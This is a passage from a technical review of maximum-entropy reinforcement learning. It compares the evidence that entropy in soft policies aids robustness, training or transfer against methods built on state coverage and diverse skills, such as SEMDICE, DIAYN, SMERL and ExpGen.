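Brekelmans and colleagues also prove that, against the best soft policy, the worst-case cut to each action's reward equals the action's advantage, Q − V. This cut leaves the agent indifferent between the actions. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that the soft policy is also optimal in the standard sense for the worst-case reward function. This is a weak guarantee in the two-action example, because both actions then have a reward of 1.62 and every policy is optimal.

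The choice of penalty also changes the apparent effect of temperature. Eysenbach and Levine found, to their surprise, that a higher temperature shrinks the set of rewards a policy is robust to. Brekelmans and colleagues use the uniform reference and get the more intuitive result that a higher temperature enlarges the set. They also note that the guaranteed reward falls as the set grows.

This guarantee covers only limited changes in the task. The adversary can cut one action's reward by at most α log n, or 0.07 with two actions and α = 0.1, even if it raises every other reward without limit. In the column of cells, moving the reward from the bottom to the top cuts the reward for the final downward move by 1 and raises no other reward in that state. The average in the rule above is then greater than 1 at every temperature, so the new task is never in the set. The game shows that a soft policy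 can tolerate modest errors in each action's reward, but not that it can handle a reward that has moved elsewhere.

### What the results assume

Neither result shows how to get a suitable reward function from a source task. Eysenbach and Levine prove that some reward exists for which MaxEnt training solves the retry problem, but they concede that the proof doesn't construct it. They argue in defence that MaxEnt training always minimises the expected number of tries for some set of beliefs, even if nobody knows which. The same is true of every policy that gives each trajectory a positive probability, because any such policy is optimal for beliefs proportional to π². For example, the (0.9, 0.1) policy in the first table is optimal if the likely task has a probability of 0.988, and ε-greedy noise can produce that policy without an entropy term in training.

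The adversarial result has a similar gap. Eysenbach and Levine show that, for any collection of possible rewards, MaxEnt training can find the policy with the best worst case. However, the reward it needs is the logarithm of that policy's own probabilities, so writing it down requires already knowing the policy. They also offer an approximate method, which needs a list of the possible reward functions in advance and alternates between adjusting a single training reward and computing the soft policy for it. On ten problems with five actions and five possible rewards each, this method reached 91 per cent of the best possible worst-case score, compared with 60 per cent for random choice.

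The retry problem also requires the reward to express beliefs about future tasks. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021), Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, including Levine, start from the reward and work out which beliefs would make the soft policy optimal. In a problem with a single choice, a soft policy trained on reward r at temperature α is the best retry policy for an agent whose beliefs about which action the next task needs are proportional to exp(2r/α). If two actions differ by 1 in reward and α = 0.1, the policy is optimal for an agent that believes the next task is about 485 million times as likely to need the higher-reward action. A designer who sets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal is unlikely to hold such a belief.

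The agent in the retry problem also never learns from its failures. Ghosh and colleagues show that an agent with a memory does best by trying the likeliest option first and moving on to the next if it fails. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this takes 1.1 tries on average, compared with 1.6 without memory. With ten equally likely tasks, it takes 5.5 instead of 10. Eysenbach and Levine call the assumption that the agent doesn't learn strong but realistic where a failure reveals nothing about the true task. An agent that fine-tunes on a target task does learn between attempts, so the result at best models the wait before its first success.

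An experiment by Ghosh and colleagues shows both the value and the limits of randomness. An agent had to label a picture of a piece of clothing, guessing among ten labels until it was right, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess and a maximum of 20 guesses. The researchers trained it on 10,000 pictures with a neural-network version of Q-learning, which produced a deterministic policy. On a new picture, the agent was either right at once or repeated the same wrong label. Two variants did better on new pictures, one that guessed at random after its first mistake and one that worked by elimination, although all three agents did equally well in training. The first variant still made its first guess deterministically, and its later randomness came from a rule that the researchers added afterwards.

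Randomness can also be in the wrong place. In another of their examples, an agent makes a series of left or right choices, and the exit is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right. If the agent ends up anywhere else, it goes back to the start. The best policy without memory flips a coin for the first choice and then keeps going in the same direction, which takes two tries on average. With 50 choices, an agent that keeps its direction with a probability of only 0.9 each time needs about 350 tries. A deterministic agent that picks the wrong side never finds the exit. The agent should be random only where it is uncertain about the task, but an entropy term rewards randomness everywhere.

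Ghosh and colleagues built a method, LEEP, around this idea. It trains four policies on different samples of the training levels, penalises them for disagreeing, and combines them by giving each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns to it. The combined policy therefore stays random mainly where the training data allow the policies to disagree. They compared LEEP with PPO with an entropy bonus on four video games with computer-generated levels. After training on 200 levels, LEEP did better on new levels in three games and matched PPO in the fourth. This result counts against a uniform entropy bonus, though not directly against full MaxEnt training.

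### What a soft policy keeps from its source task

The formula for the soft policy sets a more basic limit on the options argument. If one action has a soft Q-value lower than another's by some gap, the agent chooses it exp(−gap/α) times as often. With two actions, the worse one comes up this often:

| Gap in soft Q-value | α = 1 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 2.1 | 1 in 3.7 |
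| 0.5 | 1 in 2.6 | 1 in 149 |
| 1 | 1 in 3.7 | 1 in 22,000 |

At α = 0.1, an action worth 1 less than the best is about 22,000 times less likely to be chosen. An agent that needs that action on the target task would find it about as slowly as if it had trained with no entropy and added a tiny amount of noise. Small losses also add up over a long behaviour. In a deterministic environment with no discounting, a trajectory that earns 0.1 less than the best one at each of ten steps is also about 22,000 times less likely than the best.

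A higher temperature keeps more alternatives but reduces reward on the source task. When two actions differ in value by 1 and α = 1, the agent takes the worse one 27 per cent of the time and loses an average of 0.27 per choice.

The soft policy therefore keeps actions that were nearly optimal on the source task, which may not be the ones the target task needs. Ghosh and colleagues give an example with two equally likely worlds and three actions. Staying put gives a reward of 0 in both worlds. One switch gives 1 in the first world and −2 in the second, and the other does the reverse. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in should always stay, since either switch has an average reward of −0.5. But in the first world staying gives 1 less than the better switch, so a soft agent trained there at α = 0.1 stays only about once in 22,000 choices.

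The same problem arises in the column of cells when the reward moves. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the soft policy for a reward at the bottom moves up from the middle cell 17 per cent of the time. But moving up from the highest inner cell ends the episode with no reward and gives up a soft value of 0.84, so the agent moves up from there only about once in 4,500 visits. If the reward moves to the top, an agent that starts in the middle reaches it about once in 18,000 episodes. The policy that moved up with a probability of 0.1 in every cell reached it once in 82, although it has less action entropy in the middle cell. Most of the soft policy's entropy is in detours on the way to the old reward, which don't help an agent reach a new one.

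### What proponents can reply

The most direct reply is that the source task should be broad. If a robot earns the same reward for running in any direction, the gap between directions is zero, and a soft policy can keep all of them at any temperature. Haarnoja and colleagues designed their source task this way. On this view, the column example is not a fair test, because its source task favours a single destination and no method could be expected to keep the other one. However, this reply narrows the case for entropy, since whoever designs the source task has to anticipate which differences will matter later.

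Proponents can also point to cases in which the useful alternative was only slightly worse in training. Ghosh and colleagues describe a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. In the training zoos, it can read a map perfectly, while looking through the windows works 95 per cent of the time. With a reward of 1 for success, the strategies' expected rewards differ by 0.05, and a maximum-entropy agent choosing between them at α = 0.1 looks through the windows 38 per cent of the time. Suppose its map-reading works in only 60 per cent of new zoos. A reward-maximising agent would then find the otters 60 per cent of the time, and the maximum-entropy agent 73 per cent. Always looking through the windows would work 95 per cent of the time, but standard training gives the agent no reason to keep that strategy.

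The temperature needn't stay at 0.1, since the automatic rule that Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018 raises it when the policy becomes too predictable. But the rule doesn't control which alternatives the policy keeps, and an agent can satisfy it by varying its torques slightly around one way of walking.

Eysenbach and Levine could also reply that real rewards often express beliefs about the goal. In many applications, they argue, the designer doesn't know the true goal and supplies an imperfect guess, as with a household robot that has to infer what its user wants. If the designer rates options by how plausible they are, a policy that hedges in proportion to those ratings is sensible. This argument applies better to a robot that may misunderstand an instruction than to one that will later receive an entirely different job.

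Eysenbach's 2021 account makes a more modest claim, that MaxEnt training offers some robustness with very little extra machinery. He doesn't claim that it beats methods designed for robustness. A designer who can't list the possible target tasks can't use the approximate method above, and may reasonably accept MaxEnt training as a simple but imperfect alternative.

Even when a soft policy keeps several good behaviours, an agent may not be able to use them separately. Cohen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration*, accept that MaxEnt policies show all reasonably good behaviours, but object that a single random policy mixes them together. Their method trains a set of labelled policies and a second network that learns to guess the label from the state and action. Each policy's training objective combines reward, entropy and a bonus for being easy to identify. Without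 the entropy term, the policies could become identifiable by each settling on a different fixed action. Cohen and colleagues prove that the set of policies captures approximately the same behaviours as the single soft policy. They suggest that separate policies would be easier to reuse on a new task, since an agent could pick the one behaviour it needs.

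## The case that entropy only helps training

Another view is that entropy is only a training aid. Its proponents agree that a random policy learns better, but they think the trained agent loses nothing of value when the randomness is removed. They see the temperature, like the learning rate, as a setting that matters only during training.

### The price of staying random

In a fully observed task, some deterministic policy always earns the maximum expected reward, so randomness in a finished agent cannot increase its expected reward. The soft-optimal policy maximizes total reward plus α times entropy, and entropy is never negative when the set of actions is finite. Its expected reward therefore falls short of the maximum by at most α times its total entropy. With four actions and γ = 0.99, that entropy is at most 100 log 4, or about 139, so the shortfall is at most 13.9 at α = 0.1 and 1.4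 at α = 0.01.

Lowering the temperature towards zero removes this drawback. SAC's automatic rule usually lowers it part of the way. Yu and colleagues note that the official version starts at α = 1 and that the temperature typically falls to a small value, so training ends close to standard reward maximisation.

A simpler method is to replace the policy's random action with its central one, as Haarnoja and colleagues did when testing SAC. *Diffusion Actor-Critic* (2024) describes training a random policy and testing a deterministic one as common practice, though its agent draws ten actions in each state and takes the one with the highest estimated value. *OASIS* (2026) also follows the practice, training a mobile robot's navigation policy with SAC and testing it deterministically.

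One exception appears in *Generalizing soft actor-critic algorithms to discrete action spaces* (2024), where an agent that plays Atari games scored slightly better when it kept sampling its actions in tests. Its designers still reduced the entropy weight during training because they wanted a more deterministic policy by the end.

### Exploration and a smoother problem

Entropy keeps the agent trying actions that currently look worse. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025), Zhang, Chang and Gao test this on a task where an agent must get past a wall. The agent earns reward for getting closer to the goal, plus 500 for reaching it, and loses 200 for hitting the wall. PPO, with no entropy bonus, settled on a spot just in front of the wall. Its spread of actions then shrank, so it stopped sampling the moves that lead around the ends. SAC, whose objective rewards entropy,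 got past the wall. An agent that has learned the way around no longer needs to act randomly.

Entropy may also make the learning problem easier. Most algorithms change a policy in small steps that raise expected reward, so they can get stuck where every small step lowers it. Suppose an action is a single number, and the reward has two bell-shaped hills, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. One hill is at 0 with height 0.5, and the other is at 1 with height 1. An agent that starts at 0 with little noise stays there.

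If the agent adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, its expected reward becomes an average over nearby actions. The two hills merge into one, with its top at 0.81. The agent climbs to that point, where it earns only 0.37 on average because of the noise. As the noise shrinks, the agent moves to the top of the better hill and earns 1.

Eysenbach and Levine object that a smoother problem is still the wrong problem, and that smoothness alone doesn't explain why solving it gives a good solution to the original. The example suggests that the noise must be removed before training ends. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) tested this in a grid of 25 cells with a large reward in one corner and a smaller one in another. They calculated the effect of every policy change exactly, so there were no sampling errors. Without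 entropy, about 25 per cent of random starting policies ended at a poor solution. When they added an entropy term and reduced it during training, none did.

They then trained three simulated robots with Gaussian policies, setting the noise level directly instead of rewarding entropy. They scored each policy with its noise switched off. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, and on Walker2d, final rewards were two to eight times higher after training with more noise than with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best learning rate was also ten times larger at a standard deviation of 1 than at 0.1. On HalfCheetah, final rewards were similar at all noise levels.

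Ahmed and colleagues also examined a poor solution on Hopper. With no noise, expected reward curved downwards in 84 per cent of the directions they tried, as it does at the top of a hill. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, the downward curvature almost disappeared, and expected reward rose all the way along a straight line to a much better policy. Such paths didn't exist for every pair of solutions, and they warn that five runs per setting allow only broad conclusions. Still, the gains on Hopper and Walker2d came from noise during training, with no entropy reward, and the policies were tested without randomness.

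### Entropy in the current choice and in the future

Neither of these benefits obviously requires the agent to value future entropy. Yu and colleagues tested this in January 2022 by comparing SAC with SACLite, which leaves future entropy, which they call the entropy reward, out of the value function. They also built SACZero, which keeps the entropy reward but subtracts its running average so that it doesn't raise or lower rewards overall.

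The first experiment used a chain of five positions. The agent starts at the left end and loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the right end, where the episode stops. Actions run from −1 to 1, and only those above 0.8 move it right. A uniform policy has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69, which adds 0.14 per step at α = 0.2. After the step penalty, the agent therefore gains about 0.09 for each step it stays in the episode. At γ = 0.99, never finishing would have a soft value of 9 and a true value of −5. With a fixed temperature, SAC made almost no progress, while SACLite and SACZero learned the task. With an adjustable temperature, SAC eventually succeeded, but more slowly.

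The same thing happened with a two-legged robot that earned reward for walking forward and lost 100 for falling. After about a million steps of training, SAC's robot learned to do the splits, which kept episodes going until the time limit and let it collect the entropy bonus without walking. By two million steps the bonus had become very small, but the robot still hadn't fully recovered. SACLite avoided the problem.

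Yu and colleagues then compared the methods on 26 tasks and mostly published learning curves instead of final scores.

| Tasks | SAC compared with SACLite |
|---|---|
| Four robot-arm tasks | Much worse at pushing a box and at picking one up and placing it |
| Four games and driving tasks | Clearly worse on both walking tasks |
| Four simulated running robots | Very similar |
| Eight tasks from the DeepMind Control suite | Much worse on three, almost the same on five |
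| Six navigation tasks with a safety limit | Slower to learn on most, and above the limit on some pushing tasks |

To test a change of task, Yu and colleagues trained an agent to cross a square map, then put an L-shaped obstacle in its way without further training. Over 500 episodes with randomly sampled actions, SAC averaged 9.46 and SACLite 9.68. The best possible score without the obstacle was about 10.3. Rewarding future entropy therefore gave no advantage on this change in dynamics. But SACLite still learned a stochastic policy and used it in the test, so the result doesn't show that the agent could have done without randomness. Yu and colleagues also state that they aren't arguing that the MaxEnt objective is unnecessary, only that its entropy reward has a hidden drawback.

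Later work has mostly supported them. SAC works poorly on Atari games, where the agent picks from a list of actions. In *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025) traced most of the trouble to future entropy. Removing it from the value function was enough on its own to greatly improve scores across 20 games. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance, the altered SAC averaged 0.92 over the middle half of all runs, against 0.78 for DQN (a neural-network version of Q-learning) and 0.68 for PPO.

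They also removed entropy from the policy update. With one training step per update, every method's policy quickly lost its randomness and scored about zero. With ten steps, the best of their new methods recovered to 1.12, close to the 1.22 it had reached with entropy in the policy update, while SAC stayed at zero. Unlike SAC, the new methods penalize moving too far from the previous policy in one update. So an agent needs some way to avoid becoming predictable too early, but it doesn't have to be an entropy term.

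*Entropy Regularizing Activation* (Kang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) removes entropy from the training objective. The last layer of the policy network sets the spread of each action dimension so that total entropy can't fall below a chosen floor, and training maximises reward alone. On HumanoidBench, a set of hard tasks for a simulated humanoid, this improved on SAC by more than 30 per cent. The policy stays random throughout, so the result shows that an agent can have randomness without the entropy reward, but not that it should give up randomness at the end.

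### When future entropy favours the wrong action

Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that future entropy can make the wrong action look better even after training has converged. In an example they constructed, an agent picks a number between −1 and 1. Any negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad state. In the good state, an action within 0.1 of zero gets a reward of 1 and any other action gets −20. In the bad state, every action gets −1. The discount factor is 0.99 and the temperature is 1.

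| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Best available reward | 1 | −1 |
| Width of the range that earns it | 0.2 | 2 |
| Soft value | log(0.2e) = −0.61 | log(2/e) = −0.31 |
| Soft Q-value of going there | −0.603 | −0.304 |

The bad state has the higher soft value because the agent can take any action there. The soft-optimal policy therefore goes to the bad state 57 per cent of the time. SAC did worse because its Gaussian policy settled in the middle of the wrong half, so almost every episode ended in a loss. PPO chose the correct half.

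Zhang and colleagues prove that, at any state of any task with continuous actions, they can insert extra states that make the soft-optimal policy there match any distribution, even the worst one, without changing the policy that maximizes reward. More data or better exploration can't correct this error because it comes from the objective. The proof relies on specially designed states, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does.

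To look for it in practice, they compared SAC at α = 0.2 with PPO without an entropy bonus on six control tasks, with five runs each. SAC did worse on the three tasks with the most demanding dynamics: a vehicle following a track at high speed, a four-rotor drone following a path, and a four-legged robot. It did much better on the wall task, Hopper, and a two-link arm that has to swing upright. SAC learned quickly on a simplified drone where it controlled only overall thrust and pitch, but it always failed when it had to control all four rotors separately.

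PPO and SAC differ in many ways besides entropy, so comparing their scores can't show whether entropy caused the difference. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a second Q-network on SAC's experience, leaving out future entropy. In one state where the vehicle was about to leave the track, the soft Q-values were highest for driving further off it, where the policy would be more random. The plain Q-values were highest for a small set of actions that steered back and braked, which is what PPO had learned to do.

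They also built SAC-AdaEnt, which compares the two sets of Q-values in each state and uses the plain Q-values when the two sets differ too much. The policy update still rewards randomness in the current action, so in those states the method behaves much like SACLite. They applied the same change to soft Q-learning. In the average scores below, higher is better.

| Method | Vehicle | Drone | Hopper |
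|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 | −475 | 3,484 |
| SAC, automatic temperature | −1,552 | −667 | 2,572 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 | −248 | 3,285 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 | −6,082 | 2,998 |
| Soft Q-learning with the same change | −2,078 | −4,499 | 3,116 |

The improvement is clearest on the drone task, where SAC-AdaEnt roughly halved the loss and reduced the standard deviation from 245 to 45. It is less certain on the vehicle task, where the SAC scores have standard deviations between 640 and 870. Zhang and colleagues don't recommend SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm, because comparing the two sets of values becomes unrealistic when there are many action dimensions.

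### Precision and robustness

The same preference for states where many actions are acceptable can be useful. On Hopper, SAC leaned forward in a risky way that had lower plain Q-values at the time but led to better hopping later.

It can also protect an agent whose movements are imprecise. In the constructed example, suppose the agent's motors add random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Even if the agent aims exactly at zero in the good state, it lands in the safe range only 68 per cent of the time, and its average reward there is about −5.7. The bad state is better, because the loss there is always 1. The same holds for any standard deviation above about 0.06, or 3 per cent of the action range.

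SAC's choice is therefore a mistake only if the agent can execute actions exactly, because the entropy term then makes it give up reward to avoid a risk it doesn't face. Otherwise, the term steers it away from situations where small errors are disastrous.

Precision matters more in long tasks because the entropy differences add up. Suppose an agent must keep its action within a tenth of the range at every step to stay on course, but can take any action once it is off course. Going off course then earns an extra entropy bonus of α log 10 per step. At γ = 0.99 this totals 230α, or 46 units of reward at α = 0.2. Small errors in a drone's rotor speeds can easily lead to this situation if the episode continues after the drone leaves its path.

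### Tuning and transfer

One reply is that these failures come from a badly chosen temperature. In the constructed example, the good state has the higher soft value when α is below 0.87, so the agent would choose correctly at the α = 0.2 that Zhang and colleagues used for their control tasks. Asad and colleagues also found that SAC performed well on Atari games with future entropy left in, as long as they tuned a fixed temperature for each game.

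Zhang and colleagues answer that a similar trap exists at every temperature. In their example, the agent still prefers the bad state if its reward lies between 1 − 2.3α and 1. At α = 0.2 the reward must be above 0.54, so the agent loses less than 0.46 by choosing that state. A lower temperature reduces the possible loss but doesn't eliminate it. They also tried SAC's automatic rule, which helped on the vehicle task, hurt on the drone task and never outperformed PPO on the tasks that need precision. But that rule adjusts the temperature to reach a preset amount of entropy, not the best score, so it isn't a thorough search for the best temperature.

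Zhan and colleagues searched more widely, and their results suggest that the best entropy target is low but not as low as possible. On Humanoid, their method scored 11,382 with the usual negative target. Multiplying the target by 10, 20 and 30, which reduces randomness further each time, gave 12,118, 12,542 and 11,747. Yu and colleagues similarly found that starting the temperature at 0.1 instead of 1 helped SAC on the easier walking task but hurt SACLite on the harder one, where the agent needed more exploration.

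A second reply is that almost all of these scores come from the task the agent trained on. They show that a deterministic policy is enough for that task, which the theory already implied, but they can't show that a policy's remaining randomness is useless on another task. The obstacle test is the main exception, but both agents in it used stochastic policies.

How an engineer removes the entropy also matters. Testing with the central action leaves the policy's learned spread in the network, so the engineer can sample from it again when the task changes. Lowering the temperature during training erases that spread, because even slightly worse actions become very rare. If the new task needs one of those actions, the agent has to rediscover it, unless added noise works just as well as the learned spread.

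## The case that diversity of states or skills matters more

Some researchers think the randomness of an agent's individual actions is the wrong thing to measure, because random actions are a poor way to reach many different states or learn several skills.

### Coin flips in a corridor

Suppose an agent in a long corridor moves one cell left or right at each of 100 steps. If it flips a coin before every move, most of its steps cancel out. Each step adds 1 to the expected square of its distance from the start, so it typically ends √100 = 10 cells away. If it flips a coin once and keeps going in that direction, it ends 100 cells away.

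| | Coin flip at every step | One coin flip, then straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Action entropy per step | 0.693 | 0.007 |
| Typical final distance from the start | 10 cells | 100 cells |
| Different cells visited per episode | about 16 | 101 |
| Average number of episodes to reach a cell 50 to the right | 2.7 million | 2 |

The agent doesn't need memory to keep its direction. It can choose left or right with equal probability in the starting cell, then always move right in cells to the right of the start and left in cells to the left.

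Without a reward, MaxEnt training produces an agent that chooses actions uniformly at random, because only action entropy counts. Adding a reward doesn't always change this. Suppose an agent moves left or right along a line for exactly 100 steps and earns an undiscounted reward of 1 the first time it gets 50 cells from the start in either direction. Only about one path in 1.3 million earns the reward, so keeping to those paths lowers the entropy term by α log(1.3 million), or 14.1α. At α = 0.1 the loss is 1.41, more than the reward of 1, and the agent earns the reward in under 2 per cent of episodes. At α = 0.05 the loss is only 0.71, and the agent earns the reward in 99.7 per cent of episodes.

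### Spreading visits evenly

*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) proposes that an agent with no reward should maximize its state entropy. Averaging the action probabilities of two policies can ruin state coverage. In the corridor, averaging "always left" and "always right" gives a coin flip at every step, whereas choosing one at the start of each episode gives the agent that travels 100 cells.

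Their method therefore builds a mixture of policies and uses one policy for each whole episode. It repeats four steps:

1. Estimate how often the current mixture visits each state.
2. Assign each state a reward that is higher the less often the mixture visits it.
3. Train a new policy to maximise that reward.
4. Add the new policy to the mixture with a small weight, and scale down the other weights.

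With enough rounds, the mixture's state entropy gets as close to the maximum as the designer chooses. A single policy can reproduce the mixture's coverage by taking each action in each state as often as the mixture does. In the corridor, this gives the rule that flips a coin only in the starting cell. The method needs no reward for action entropy, and the resulting policy is random only where the agent's routes divide.

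### The regret argument

Why should broad coverage help with a later task? Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, give a theoretical answer. They describe an agent by its state distribution ρ, which is the share of its time that it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. After the agent has settled on ρ, an adversary chooses a reward for each state. The agent then moves to a new distribution ρ*, at a total cost of

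regret + KL(ρ*‖ρ)

Regret is the highest possible reward minus the reward that ρ* earns. The KL term penalizes moving away from the old behaviour. Unlike the agent in the retry problem, this agent can adapt to its task.

The adversary can make the rewards so large that any regret outweighs the penalty for moving away from ρ. The agent must then move all the way to the best distribution for the new reward, so its penalty is the KL divergence of that distribution from ρ. The best starting point is the ρ that minimizes the largest such divergence.

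Suppose an agent can divide its time among three rooms however it likes. If the new reward is in one room, the agent must spend all its time there, and the penalty for moving is log(1/share), where "share" is the fraction of its time it used to spend in that room.

| Starting shares of rooms 1, 2 and 3 | Cost if the reward is in room 1 | Cost if it is in room 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | infinite |
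| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.22 | 2.30 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 1.10 | 1.10 |

An even spread over states does not always have the lowest worst-case cost, because that depends on which distributions the environment allows. Lee, Sun and Abbeel (2025), in *SEMDICE*, argue that it does to justify training for state entropy, and conclude that an even spread is always the best start. As a counterexample, suppose the agent can either stay in room 1 or walk a loop that divides its time equally between rooms 2 and 3. With an even spread over the rooms, the worst-case cost is 1.10, when the reward is in room 1. If the agent spends half its time in room 1 and half on the loop, the worst-case cost is 0.69, although its state entropy is lower, at 1.04 instead of 1.10.

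Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their model of adaptation is idealised. In the model, the agent moves directly to a new state distribution, without collecting data or working out which changes to its neural network would produce that distribution. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect broad coverage to help, but it doesn't establish how many fine-tuning steps this will save.

### SEMDICE and the pretraining benchmark

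Many earlier methods reward an agent for reaching states that are far from those in its stored experience. Lee and colleagues object that this makes the stored experience more varied, but not necessarily the states the policy visits. In the corridor, an agent that always went left in the first half of training and always right in the second would have varied experience, but fine-tuning would start from a policy that only goes right.

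SEMDICE optimises the state distribution itself, maximising its entropy minus a penalty for moving too far from the stored experience. The solution must be a distribution that some policy could produce, with the flow of visits into each state matching the flow out. This problem has a single best solution, which SEMDICE can search for using experience from any policy. It then trains a policy to match the solution.

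In 100 runs on randomly generated problems with 20 states and 4 actions, SEMDICE was the only method in the main comparison that converged to the policy with the highest state entropy. A method that used only experience from the current policy could also reach it, but needed about 100 times as many samples.

To test whether the coverage helped with later tasks, Lee and colleagues used the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (URLB), which has 12 tasks. A simulated two-legged walker must stand, walk, run or flip, a four-legged robot must stand, walk, run or jump, and a robot arm must reach one of four targets. Each agent trains for 2 million steps without a task reward, then for 100,000 steps on one task.

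SEMDICE adapted faster than every method based on state entropy or on prediction error, which rewards an agent for reaching states it predicts badly. It adapted more slowly than CIC, which learns separate skills. The comparison used ten runs per task, but the charts combine all 12 tasks. The networks were about a quarter of the benchmark's usual width, so the ranking could differ at full width.

The walker results also leave open how much state entropy explains. By the end of pretraining, three of the methods that SEMDICE beat overall had reached about the same state entropy as SEMDICE on the walker. SEMDICE reached that level much sooner, but the combined charts don't show whether it also adapted faster on the walker tasks.

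### Learning separate skills

Skill-based methods learn a set of behaviours that an observer could tell apart. DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") is a well-known example. Like the method of Cohen and colleagues, it trains labelled policies alongside a discriminator, a network that predicts the label. DIAYN draws a new label at random for each episode, and its discriminator predicts the label from the states the agent visits, not from its actions. The agent's reward is log q(z|s) − log p(z), where q(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct label and p(z) is the probability of drawing that label. With five equally likely labels, the reward is log 5 ≈ 1.61 for a confident correct prediction and 0 for a prediction at chance level.

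DIAYN rewards an agent for reaching states from which its current skill can be identified. Having three buttons with the same effect adds nothing to this reward, although it would raise a soft value, which includes the entropy of the agent's actions. DIAYN also has an action-entropy term, but the agent can still travel in a consistent direction under each skill label.

DIAYN's reward approximates the mutual information between labels and states, which measures how much a state reveals about the label. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that maximising this quantity also solves their regret problem, because the average state distribution of the resulting skills is the best starting point. In the example with the loop, the two skills are staying in room 1 and walking the loop, and the best starting point splits the agent's time equally between them.

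They also prove that, under a mild condition, this method learns no more distinct skills than there are states. There can be far more behaviours that are optimal for some reward. With 20 states and 4 actions, there could be as many as 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, compared with at most 20 skills. An agent that just picks its best skill will therefore often fall short on a new task, and the skills are more useful as a starting point for further training.

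### Several good ways to do one task

Skills learned without a task reward may not help with any task an engineer cares about. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) therefore combines a task reward with a diversity reward. Its method, SMERL, first trains an ordinary SAC agent to see how much reward the task allows. It then trains a second SAC policy that takes one of five labels as input and can learn a different behaviour for each. Every episode earns the task reward, but only episodes that come within 10 per cent of the first agent's return also earn the diversity reward. When the task changes, the agent tries each of the five behaviours for one episode and keeps the best, with no further training.

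In a small square arena, SMERL learned distinct routes to a goal in the opposite corner. Nearly all of SAC's paths went straight to the goal, so an obstacle on that line would block them.

In the main tests, on simulated HalfCheetah, Walker and Hopper robots, Kumar and colleagues put an obstacle in the robot's way, pushed one of its joints, or disabled some of its motors for part of the episode. Over three runs, SMERL matched or beat SAC on all three robots and all three types of change. They also trained a version of SAC with five labels but no diversity reward, and gave it the same five trials as SMERL. This version beat single-policy SAC in every test except HalfCheetah with an obstacle, but SMERL was still more robust overall. All these agents used their mean action in the tests, so SMERL's advantage came from having different behaviours rather than random actions.

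The SMERL paper shows its comparison with SAC as curves, but it gives scores for each of SMERL's five behaviours in one training run. On HalfCheetah, scores closer to zero are better.

| Push on a joint | Behaviour 1 | Behaviour 2 | Behaviour 3 | Behaviour 4 | Behaviour 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | **−72** |
| 300 | **−223** | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | **−284** | −1,196 | −670 |
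| 900 | −1,249 | **−1,238** | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

At a push of 500, the behaviour that did best on the source task scored −670, while the best of the five behaviours scored −284. On Hopper, the behaviour that did best without a push fell from 664 to 191 under the strongest push in the results table, while another behaviour still scored 635. But when HalfCheetah faced an obstacle, behaviour 5 was best at every obstacle height, so having the other four did not improve the score.

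None of the behaviours succeeded under a push of 900 on HalfCheetah. Kumar and colleagues expect SMERL to help only if the best behaviour for the changed task is also nearly optimal on the source task. A soft policy has a similar limit, but it also very rarely produces slightly worse behaviours, whereas SMERL gives each of its five behaviours a full trial.

The comparison favours SMERL because its settings were chosen using one of the test conditions, HalfCheetah with a low obstacle, and its training needs an extra SAC run. Adding the diversity reward to every episode, regardless of return, generally did no better than SMERL, though it did better on Walker when the motors failed.

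### Exploring new game levels

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, compare random actions with state coverage more directly. They trained agents on 200 levels of each game in Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. One type of agent maximised the game's reward. Another, which had a memory, maximised state entropy by seeking screens unlike those it had seen earlier in the episode. The table shows how much lower each agent's score was on new levels than on the training levels.

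| Game | Trained for reward | Trained for state entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| Jumper | 27.5% | 8.5% |
| Miner | 13.1% | 4.3% |

Each type of agent has its own scoring system here, so the table shows that exploration carries over to new levels, but not that exploring agents win the games. The gap also varies. In separate runs with different settings for the exploration reward, the exploring agent lost between 7.7 and 19.7 per cent on Maze.

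Zisselman and colleagues suggest that an agent can memorise a route to the reward in each training maze, but that exploration is harder to memorise. A general rule, such as following the wall on one side, works in mazes the agent has never seen.

Their method, ExpGen, uses this difference. It trains ten reward-seeking networks and one exploring policy. On Maze, the agent follows the reward-seeking networks when at least six agree on an action. Otherwise it follows the exploring policy for a short, random number of steps, in the hope of reaching a place where they do agree. These are the average scores on new mazes, where the maximum is 10:

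| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| Ten networks, with random actions when they disagree | 6.2 |
| LEEP, the method that Ghosh and colleagues built | 6.6 |
| ExpGen | 8.2 |

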